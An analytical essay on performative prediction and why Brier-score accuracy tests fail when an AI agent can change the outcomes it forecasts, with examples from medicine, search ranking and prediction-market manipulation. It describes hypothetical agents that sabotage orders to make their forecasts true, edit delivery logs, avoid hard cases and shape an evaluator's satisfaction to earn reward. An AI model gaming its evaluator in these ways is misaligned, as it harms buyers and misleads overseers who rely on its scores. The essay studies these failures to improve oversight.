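# When an AI agent makes an evaluator's beliefs true by changing the world

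## The accuracy test and the assumption it rests on

Performative influence makes a belief or forecast more or less true by changing the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in *Performative Prediction*. A video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and it fills up.

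The subject matters for overseeing AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. An agent usually has an evaluator, the person or system that judges the agent and whose beliefs the agent influences. For example, an AI agent that handles purchasing tells its evaluator whether a supplier is likely to deliver on time, and it can also email the supplier.

An explanation is useful only if it changes the evaluator's beliefs, so developers want an agent to have some influence. But they need to tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation, both in training, where the evaluator's approval often serves as the reward, and in use, where people act on what the agent tells them.

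### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between manipulation and rational persuasion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They describe rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They call the distinction contentious in practice. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, draw a similar line and concede that it is hard to maintain. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound health research while shaming the client's body.

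Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and each has ordinary counterexamples. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) collects many of them. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target can hardly fail to notice them. If it is any non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview counts. If it is trickery, peer pressure doesn't count, because the peers may be truthful about how they will react.

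Manipulation is also hard to measure. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing notions of manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find obstacles to measuring each. Some tests of intent require access to the agent's model of the world, which in a language model is implicit and hard to read out. A researcher who asks people whether a system changed their behaviour may nudge them into answering yes. Measuring harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise.

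### The accuracy test

The accuracy test avoids most of these problems with a simpler rule, which counts influence on an evaluator as legitimate if it makes the evaluator's beliefs more accurate. To apply it, one asks the evaluator for a probability before and after the agent speaks, then compares both answers with the eventual outcome. Nobody has to judge the agent's intentions or decide whether an appeal to fear counts as an argument.

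The idea has a precedent in the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who proposed judging social practices, such as asking a friend or trusting testimony, by whether they bring people closer to the truth. As Olsson (2011) explains in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, a practice gets credit when it raises people's degree of belief in the true answer. In one of Goldman's examples, four people's average degree of belief in a true proposition rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice's score on that occasion is 0.20.

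The test also catches a fault that a ban on lying would miss. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a human overseer interprets it. The overseer may verify the right proposition and still adopt an interpretation that the AI system selected strategically. If that interpretation leaves the overseer's beliefs less accurate, the agent fails the accuracy test even if everything it said was true.

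Experimenters already use something close to this test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, saw a debate between two copies of an AI model, and then chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI expert argued for one assigned answer, the share went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that chance easily explains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, with a 6.9% gain in accuracy from debate and a 1.3% loss from a single adviser. With comparisons like these, a developer can choose between forms of influence without first defining manipulation.

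The test is a rule that people can apply in practice, but it would be a poor full definition of manipulation. An agent that nags its evaluator into a true belief passes. So does one that frightens the evaluator into it, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) would class deliberate subversion of someone's autonomy as manipulation because of the process, whatever the resulting belief.

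### Putting a number on accuracy

Comparing accuracy requires a numerical score. The most obvious one, used in Goldman's scheme, is the degree of belief that the evaluator had placed in whatever turned out to be true. But an agent working for that score could benefit by talking people into false certainty. If an event has a 0.3 chance of happening, an evaluator who believes 0.3 can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, while an evaluator who is certain that it will not happen can expect 0.7.

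Brier loss avoids the problem. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so a lower loss is better. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not.

The measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were "playing the system", shading their forecasts to suit whatever marking scheme their employer used. A good scheme, he wrote, "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". (His own version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

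A line of algebra shows why the squared gap works. Write p for the stated probability and q for the true chance of the event. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². Averaging the two gives

expected Brier loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared distance between the belief and the chance. The remainder depends only on the chance and measures how uncertain the event is. As long as q is fixed, stating p = q minimizes the loss because it removes the first term and leaves only q(1 − q). *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI forecasting agents this way, relies on the same result.

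A scoring rule is proper if reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe several proper rules besides Brier loss, including one based on logarithms, but Brier loss is enough for the argument here.

An agent's influence passes the accuracy test if the evaluator's belief after the influence has a lower expected Brier loss than the belief before it, with both beliefs scored against the outcome that actually occurs. The agent's gain is the size of the drop in expected loss.

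### An outcome that stays put

The accuracy test depends on the condition "as long as q stays put." *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states that these rules reward accurate reports on the assumption that predictions cannot influence outcomes.

The condition held for Brier's forecasters at the US Weather Bureau without anyone having to mention it, because forecasting rain does not make it rain. It also held in the debate experiments. One question Carro and colleagues used was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight, and nothing a debater wrote in 2026 could change the answer.

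The philosophical version depends on the same condition. When nobody knows whether a proposition is true, Olsson suggests calculating how much credit a practice would get if the proposition were true and how much if it were false, then weighting each result by the probability of that case. The weights are the same whichever practice is being assessed. Using the same weights is fine for a practice like asking a meteorologist about tomorrow's weather, but much less safe for asking a purchasing agent about a delivery that the agent itself arranges.

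An agent that can act on the outcome has two ways to lower its evaluator's loss. It can tell the evaluator something true, which moves the evaluator's belief p closer to q (the informing route), or it can change the world so that q moves closer to p (the outcome route). Pushing q towards 0 or 1 through the outcome route also shrinks the q(1 − q) term, which honest explanation cannot change.

Machine learning has a close parallel. *Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes learning from steering when a firm deploys a predictor. The firm learns when it fits its predictor to existing data, and steers when it shifts people's behaviour so that new data suit the predictor better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that there are "two ways to be good at prediction". In that work, the predictions themselves shift behaviour. An AI agent can also act in other ways, such as cancelling an order or holding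 back an email.

### A supplier and a deadline

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a supplier will miss a deadline, and initially puts the probability at 0.5. If nobody interferes, the chance of a missed deadline is 0.3.

The evaluator's starting loss is 0.25. A belief of 0.5 is half a unit away from either result, so the loss is the same whether the supplier delivers late or on time. It also stays the same if the chance of lateness changes, so it can serve as a fixed baseline.

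An honest agent looks into the matter and says 0.3. The evaluator believes it. The expected loss falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, a gain of 0.04. No agent that leaves the order alone can do better than this, because 0.21 is the uncertainty in the event itself. (Brier's paper contains the same sum. It rained on three of his ten sample occasions, and a constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42, which is 0.21 on the modern scale.)

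A saboteur reports a 0.95 chance that the order will miss its deadline. The evaluator believes this report too, and the saboteur then delays the order until the chance really is 0.95. The expected loss falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, a gain of 0.2025.

Two more agents help show what the test does and does not detect. A bluffer forecasts a 0.95 chance of lateness and then does nothing. An expediter forecasts a 0.05 chance and then presses the supplier until the chance is 0.05.

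| Agent | Evaluator's new belief | Chance of a missed deadline | Expected Brier loss | Gain from 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest agent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Bluffer | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.6325 | −0.3825 |
| Saboteur | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| Expediter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |

The test works as intended against the bluffer, whose false statement leaves the evaluator worse off and who is penalized for it. The saboteur makes the same statement and differs from the bluffer only in damaging the order, but it earns about five times as much as the honest agent.

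A rule against lying would not obviously help. If the saboteur had already decided to hold up the order, 0.95 was an honest report of what it expected. Its track record would also look excellent. Out of a hundred such orders, about 95 would arrive late, as it had predicted, so an evaluator who chose between agents on their past scores would pick the saboteur over the honest agent.

The score also doesn't depend on whether the change was good. The expediter who gets the goods delivered earns the same score as the saboteur who holds them up. Most buyers would want the expediter's help, though presumably because they want the goods rather than an accurate forecast. A flat ban on affecting outcomes would rule out that help along with the sabotage. It would also stop an agent from promising a delivery and then making sure it happens.

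How must the accuracy test change so that an agent earns credit for informing its evaluator but not for making its own forecast come true?

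## Three ways an evaluator's belief can be made true

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of that name. He meant a belief that starts out false but leads people to change their behaviour in a way that makes it true. One of his examples is a student who is so sure of failing an exam that they worry instead of studying, and then fail. Another is a sound bank that collapses because its depositors have heard that it will. Merton added that the prophet then cites the result as proof of having been right from the start, and an evaluator who relies on the accuracy test has to accept that proof.

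Performative influence is broader than Merton's cases because the belief doesn't have to be false at first, and the influence can make it less true as well as more true. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* defines self-fulfilling predictions without requiring them to start out false. A prediction fulfils itself if people find it credible enough to use, the thing they are predicting responds to that use, and the predicted outcome happens as a result.

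The article also points out that some prophecies change only how an outcome comes about. Suppose doctors predict that a comatose patient will die, so they withdraw life support, and the patient dies. If the patient would have died anyway, the prediction changed only the timing and immediate cause of death. If the patient would otherwise have recovered, the prediction made itself true, but the hospital's records would look the same as in the first case.

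The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an act instead of describing one. A forecast usually doesn't bring about what it predicts by itself. Saying that a shipment will be late doesn't delay it unless somebody acts on the forecast.

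The evaluator, other people or the agent can make the evaluator's belief true. In the earlier supplier example, an evaluator who expects a late delivery may put off paying the deposit, which makes the supplier start work late. Other buyers may hear the forecast and cancel their orders, which leaves the supplier short of cash. Or the agent may hold up the order itself. If the chance of lateness ends up at 0.95 in all three cases, a belief of 0.95 gets the same Brier loss in each. But the cases differ in where an investigator would find the cause and in how much control the agent has over the result.

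### The evaluator acts on the belief

Doctors often use forecasts to decide whom to treat, and this can make a forecast come true without anyone intending it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. Experts advise it to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping, and they now die sooner, as the model predicted.

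In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of another 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Medical researchers often grade such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

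| Stage | Survival forecast, fast-growing tumours | Actual survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC | Average Brier loss, all patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the centre uses the model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| After it withdraws treatment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.205 |
| After it refits the model to the new data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.185 |

Twenty more patients die, and both scores improve. The Brier loss falls even before anyone updates the forecast. If q is the true chance of survival, a forecast of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.16 + 0.2q, which keeps falling as q falls, even when q is already below 0.4.

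Calibration does reveal the change until someone refits the model. In the middle row, only 20% of patients with a forecast of 0.4 survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, one treatment, and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody. In that setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes. Either the doctors treat the same patients as before, or their changes in treatment had no effect. Refitting the model hides the change because the new forecast of 0.2 matches the new survival rate. Yet many researchers recommend updating a model on recent data when its performance drifts.

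The same study simulated many combinations of treatment effect and patient mix. In some of the harmful combinations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient data, so they show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions but not how often it does.

A rising AUC isn't necessarily a sign of harm either. If the centre had previously treated nobody and then begun treating patients who were forecast to do well, a rise would have meant that those patients were living longer. To learn whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing their patients' survival, which doesn't require an accuracy score.

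An evaluator's response can also make a good forecast false. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of hospital models that forecast which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk forecast prompts the hospital to arrange follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the forecast counts as a mistake. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might stop using it even though it was helping patients.

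Evidence from real patients comes mainly from intensive care. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes how forecasting a poor outcome for a patient in a coma can lead doctors to withdraw life support. The withdrawal then brings about the poor outcome, and nobody finds out what would have happened if life support had continued.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients who died might have recovered if treatment had continued. Of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest, 1,431 died either after doctors withdrew life support or from organ failure or another arrest, where doctors may have held back some treatments. Three or four experts, from a pool of 38, reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up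 and left hospital alive with continued treatment. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases, and all of them did in 227. At least one put it at 10% or more in 203 cases, and all of them did in 18.

So the forecasts probably did not cause most of these deaths, though they may well have caused some. The experts' estimates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because in almost all cases the experts knew the patient had died, and they had learned from studies in which doctors withdrew life support from patients with poor forecasts.

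The German study *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing the missing outcomes. It followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. No patient who had shown two or more of the standard warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome, but some with a single sign did. The study left out patients whose treatment ended early, but 39 of those patients had test results at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly. Forecasts based on several signs therefore seem mostly informative, and the danger is greatest when doctors act on one sign alone.

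An AI agent that advises an evaluator in such a setting can affect the outcome without tools, just by stating the number, because the evaluator then acts on it.

### Other people react to it

A forecast can also come true through people the forecaster never addressed. Search engines are a good place to measure this. A ranking is roughly a forecast of which pages people will want, and the company can treat a click on the top result as a sign that the ranking was right, even though people click on that result partly because it is at the top.

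In 2024 Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt published an experiment that separates the two explanations. Volunteers installed a browser extension that quietly rearranged some of their search results at random. Because the order was random, a difference in clicks between two arrangements had to come from a result's position, not its quality. Across tens of thousands of clicks, the top result lost a substantial share of its visitors when it was moved down. The researchers discussed what this implies for competition law, using the European Union's case against Google over its shopping service. A search company that judged its rankings by clicks alone would be counting clicks caused by its own ordering as evidence that the ordering was good.

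Without an experiment like this, the effect of a forecast is hard to see. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes a causal diagram in which a person's characteristics affect the outcome both directly and through the forecast. If a bank's model always gives the same forecast to people with the same characteristics, the bank never observes how such people would have done with a different forecast, so it cannot separate the two effects however much data it has.

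Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify conditions under which the paths can be told apart. One is that the forecasts include some added randomness. Another is that they come in steps, such as a handful of risk grades. Two nearly identical borrowers can then fall on either side of a boundary and receive different grades, and a difference in how they repay is evidence that the grade affected repayment. Both methods require a record of the bank's forecasts, which many datasets leave out.

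Third-party reactions can also make a forecast false, as when drivers fill a road that was forecast to be quiet. A private remark from one agent to one evaluator will rarely have such effects, but remarks can when thousands of buyers use copies of the same purchasing agent. If every copy reports that a supplier looks shaky, each buyer sensibly moves its order elsewhere, and the supplier fails, as a bank does in a run. Each buyer is an evaluator of its own agent and a third party to everyone else's. Inspecting any one agent's conversations would not reveal anything harmful.

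### The agent acts after it has spoken

Gambling offers the clearest cases of people who commit to a forecast and then make it true. A familiar example is a boxer who bets that he will lose and then deliberately loses. A recent and unusually well-recorded example comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. A contract's price serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability. Traders can't do much to change the outcome of elections and most sports events.

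In February 2026 the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start. A correct bet paid one dollar. The answer came from a feed that combined prices from many exchanges at the moment the window closed. A trader could buy the "up" contract and then buy a large amount of Bitcoin in the last few seconds, hoping to push the price above where it started.

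Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange. After the contract's launch, net order flow in the final ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large in windows where the bet was still close to even, since a push was most likely to decide the bet there. Prices then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter in the close windows. A price move caused by real news would have lasted longer.

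The researchers then picked out the tenth of windows with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600 windows. In the other windows, a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. When a late push ran against such a side, that side lost 34% of the time. In those losses, the push made a trader's bet come true and the market's nearly certain belief false.

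Because Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, Dai and colleagues could also trace each account's gains and losses. They classified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The classification is based on who profited, because the blockchain doesn't show traders' intentions, so it may include some people who were merely lucky. Hedging, a more innocent motive, poorly explains the late trades, because the pushes overturned bets that were almost decided, and a trader with such a bet has almost nothing left to hedge.

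The strongest evidence came from a change in the rules. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which was soon calculated over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. The unusual order flow largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes stopped deciding outcomes. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the researchers' criteria had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. Some drop was expected because the researchers had selected these accounts for their earlier profits, but that can't explain why the trading pattern on Binance faded at the same time.

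The rule change also looks like a case of a third party reacting to a claim and making it false. Dai and colleagues posted their first version on June 30, Bloomberg reported it on July 15, and Polymarket announced the new rule on July 30. By the autumn, it was no longer true that people were manipulating the five-minute contract. Anyone who scored the researchers on whether the manipulation continued would have marked them down, even though their warning probably helped to end it.

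Like a bettor, an AI agent can take a position on an event, then influence the event, and be rewarded if the outcome matches the position. The bettor differs in wanting money and having no evaluator to convince. American law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but the accuracy test, as it stands, sets no such requirement for the questions an evaluator uses to score an agent.

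The agent also has the most control when it acts for itself, because it can check its progress and do more if necessary. If it relies on its evaluator or on third parties, it has to guess how they will respond, and their response may make the forecast false.

### Deception, altered records and easier questions

Performative influence is easy to confuse with several other ways in which an agent can score well or mislead people.

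In plain deception, as with the bluffer in the earlier example, the evaluator's belief stays false and the accuracy test penalizes the agent. The saboteur's evaluator ends up with a true belief about the delivery. But forecasts usually come with reasons, and the saboteur may have lied about those. If it said the delivery would be late because the supplier was badly organized, its evaluator has a true belief about the delay and a false one about its cause. An accuracy test that also covered the cause would catch this lie, as long as someone could establish the cause independently, but it would not catch a saboteur that gave no reasons.

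Altering a record changes what people later learn about an event, but not the event itself. Suppose the agent forecasts a 0.95 chance that goods will arrive late, they arrive on time, and the agent edits the delivery log to say they were late. The forecast's Brier loss is 0.0025 when scored against the log, but 0.9025 when scored against what really happened. A second source, such as the warehouse's own receipts, would expose the false entry. If the agent had really delayed the goods, the receipts would match the log, and better record-keeping would only confirm that the forecast was accurate.

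Dai and colleagues draw a similar line between trading Bitcoin to move its price and corrupting the feed that reports the price. Their case also shows that the line depends on what the forecast is about. The contract depended on whether the price would be higher at one instant, and the traders did make it higher then. But someone who read the contract as a question about what Bitcoin was worth would say that they had tampered with the measurement. Settling on a 60-second average brings the two questions closer together. An evaluator who wants to know whether a supplier is reliable, but scores the agent on one delivery date, leaves a similar gap between what they want to know and what they measure.

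An agent can also improve its score by changing which cases it has to predict. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes in which cases arrive from changes in how those cases turn out. A hospital's triage system may change which patients arrive without changing the link between their symptoms and illnesses. Follow-up care that prevents a readmission changes the outcome for a given patient.

In the purchasing example, suppose one supplier is late half the time and another is late 5% of the time. Honest forecasts for the two have expected losses of 0.25 and 0.0475, or about 0.149 on average if the agent orders equally from both. By ordering only from the second supplier, the agent cuts its average loss by about two thirds. It hasn't made any belief true, and neither supplier has become more punctual. The buyer may be glad of the change, but average scores still need careful interpretation because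 an agent with some say over its workload can look better informed by avoiding hard questions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat both kinds of shift as performativity, since a deployed model can change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. The two need to be separated when judging influence on a belief, because only a changed outcome makes the belief itself more or less true.

### When the outcome is the evaluator's own verdict

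The distinctions above assume that the evaluator can check the outcome, as with a delivery date. Sometimes the outcome is the evaluator's own later judgement. For example, an agent says "you will be satisfied with this report", and a week later the evaluator is satisfied.

A forecast that the evaluator will be satisfied can come true in many ways. The agent may have written a good report. It may have hidden the report's faults, in which case the satisfaction is real but rests on a mistake. It may have spent the week persuading the evaluator to expect less. The forecast itself may have put the evaluator in a favourable mood or made it awkward to complain. No outside record, such as a warehouse receipt, can distinguish these cases, because the only thing to check is the evaluator's satisfaction, which is the same in all of them. If developers also use the evaluator's approval as the agent's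 reward, securing that approval both makes the forecast true and earns the agent reward.

Kim (2026) discusses a closely related problem in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* An AI system infers from someone's language that the person is anxious, and adjusts its questions and advice accordingly. Later, the person's own report agrees with the system. The system may have detected the anxiety or produced some of it. It may also have changed only how the person understands an unchanged feeling, or only the words the person uses for it. Institutions can add to the effect if, for instance, a clinician reads the system's classification before making a supposedly independent assessment.

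The essay reports no experiment on people, but it suggests a useful one. Researchers can have the system make a prediction and then hide it, show it without acting on it, or act on it, and compare the results. For example, all evaluators could receive the same report, with a random half first seeing a forecast that they have an 85% chance of being satisfied. If 85% of that half were satisfied, against 70% of the others, the forecast would look perfectly calibrated among the people who saw it, but seeing it would have raised their satisfaction rate by 15 percentage points.

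This design would not detect an agent that hid the report's faults, since it would have hidden them from both groups. To catch such an agent, someone who has had no dealings with it needs to read the report, or the evaluator needs to write down in advance what a good report would contain. Part of the verdict then rests on factual questions, such as whether the figures are correct and whether the report covers every supplier.

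Criteria written in advance also have a weakness. An evaluator who asked for forty pages may read a clear ten-page report and realize that ten pages were enough. By the original criteria, the agent failed and then persuaded the evaluator to accept the failure. The evaluator might say that the agent helped them understand what they needed. Whether the evaluator learned something or gave in depends on why they changed their mind, which a satisfaction score doesn't record.

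## Forecasts that stay correct after they are announced

If announcing a forecast changes the chance of the event, perhaps no forecast about people can be accurate. The economist Oskar Morgenstern came close to this conclusion in 1928. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought this made economic forecasting impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, but that forecasts of natural events didn't have the problem.

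The earlier supplier example illustrates both his worry and the answer to it. The supplier has a 0.3 chance of missing its deadline if nobody interferes. Suppose the buyer holds back more of the deposit when the forecast chance of lateness is higher, so that announcing a probability p makes the real chance 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecaster who privately works out 0.3 and then announces it will be wrong, because the announcement raises the chance to 0.45. Announcing 0.45 would also be wrong, because the chance would then be 0.525. But if the forecaster announces 0.6, the chance becomes 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the forecast is correct.

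When someone announces a forecast p for an event, the event's true probability becomes f(p). A fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it equals the true probability after it is announced. In the supplier example, the only fixed point is 0.6.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers base their decisions on the price they expect. In a paper published the same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the one behind (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a forecaster could in principle allow for the public's reaction and still be right.

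### Why a continuous response has a fixed point

Both proofs rely on the same two conditions, according to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023). The quantity being forecast must stay within limits, as a probability does, and it must change continuously with the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

For a single probability, a drawing is enough to prove the result. Draw a square with the announced forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right corner contains all the correct forecasts, because the two numbers are equal there. The curve for f starts somewhere on the left edge, and it can't start below the diagonal, which begins at 0. It ends somewhere on the right edge, and it can't end above the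 diagonal, which finishes at 1. If you draw the curve without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, you have to touch the diagonal at least once. (The 1954 papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which extends the result to forecasts about several outcomes at once.)

The argument works even when forecasts tend to defeat themselves. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that a jam is likely, so that announcing a probability p makes the chance of a jam 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast of 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.18, and a forecast of 0.1 leaves it at 0.82. A forecast of 0.5 is correct, because it makes the chance 0.5. Morgenstern was right that forecasters who ignore their own influence will go wrong, but that doesn't mean every forecast fails.

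If the true probability jumps as the announced forecast changes, there may be no forecast that stays correct once announced. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. A forecaster announces the probability that there will be many cases. If it is above 0.5, policymakers impose social distancing, and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing, and there are many. Every forecast is wrong, because a forecast above 0.5 makes the true probability 0 and any other forecast makes it 1. Announcing 0.5 gives the smallest error, which is 0.5.

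Even when no forecast is exactly correct, one can be very close if the jumps in f are small. If f is continuous except for jumps of at most 0.02, then some forecast is off by no more than about 0.01, because a jump that crosses the diagonal must start or end within 0.01 of it.

Boeken and colleagues also describe how to avoid this problem by forecasting what will happen under each policy. In their example, the forecaster predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. This announcement affects which policy the policymakers choose, but not what happens under either policy, so both parts can be correct. The method works only if the forecast affects the number of cases solely through the policy. If the announcement also frightens people into staying at home, it again changes the number of cases that occur without distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that if all one knows is a diagram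 of what can affect what, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the conditions listed in the forecast block every path from the forecast to the outcome. An AI agent that can send emails and cancel orders has many such paths, and the conditions listed in its forecast may not block them all.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster in the 1954 model has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the buyer in the supplier example gives forecasts only half as much weight, the chance of lateness is 0.3 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast is 0.4 instead of 0.6. If the forecaster announced 0.6, expecting the buyer to give it full weight, suppliers would be late only 45% of the time. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole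 economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. Their reaction makes f slope downwards, so it can meet the diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since each wants to withdraw if the others are going to. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one doesn't, because the announcement determines what people do.

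Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for a case like this. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is correct when the part after the minus sign is zero, which happens only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. If the newspaper announces a 0.1 chance, most readers leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 0.1. If it announces 0.9, enough readers rush to the bank to make the chance 0.9.

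Now suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and corrects its forecast as it learns. It announces a probability, observes how often runs follow, and announces that frequency next time. Whether this process leads towards a fixed point depends on the slope of f there. If a forecast misses the fixed point by a small amount, the next one misses it by about that amount times the slope. At 0.1 the slope is

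1 − 1.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) × (0.1 − 0.9) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4,

so each round removes about 60% of the remaining gap. The same calculation gives 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9.

| Fixed point | Slope of f | Effect of repeated re-forecasting nearby | Expected Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Moves towards 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | Moves away from 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | Moves towards 0.9 | 0.09 |

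If a newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.5, the forecast falls to 0.476, then to 0.446, and reaches about 0.12 after ten rounds. If it starts at 0.7, the forecast rises to 0.718, then to 0.738, and reaches about 0.88 after ten rounds. Every starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. Two newspapers could therefore follow the same honest procedure with the same kind of bank and both end up with correct forecasts, one of 0.1 and the other of 0.9.

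They would also get the same score. At a fixed point, the belief equals the chance, so the expected Brier loss is just the uncertainty of the event, p(1 − p). That is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in one case and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the other. The accuracy test gives no reason to prefer a world in which one bank in ten suffers a run to a world in which nine in ten do, though depositors would have a strong preference. (A newspaper that wanted the best possible score would announce none of the three correct forecasts.)

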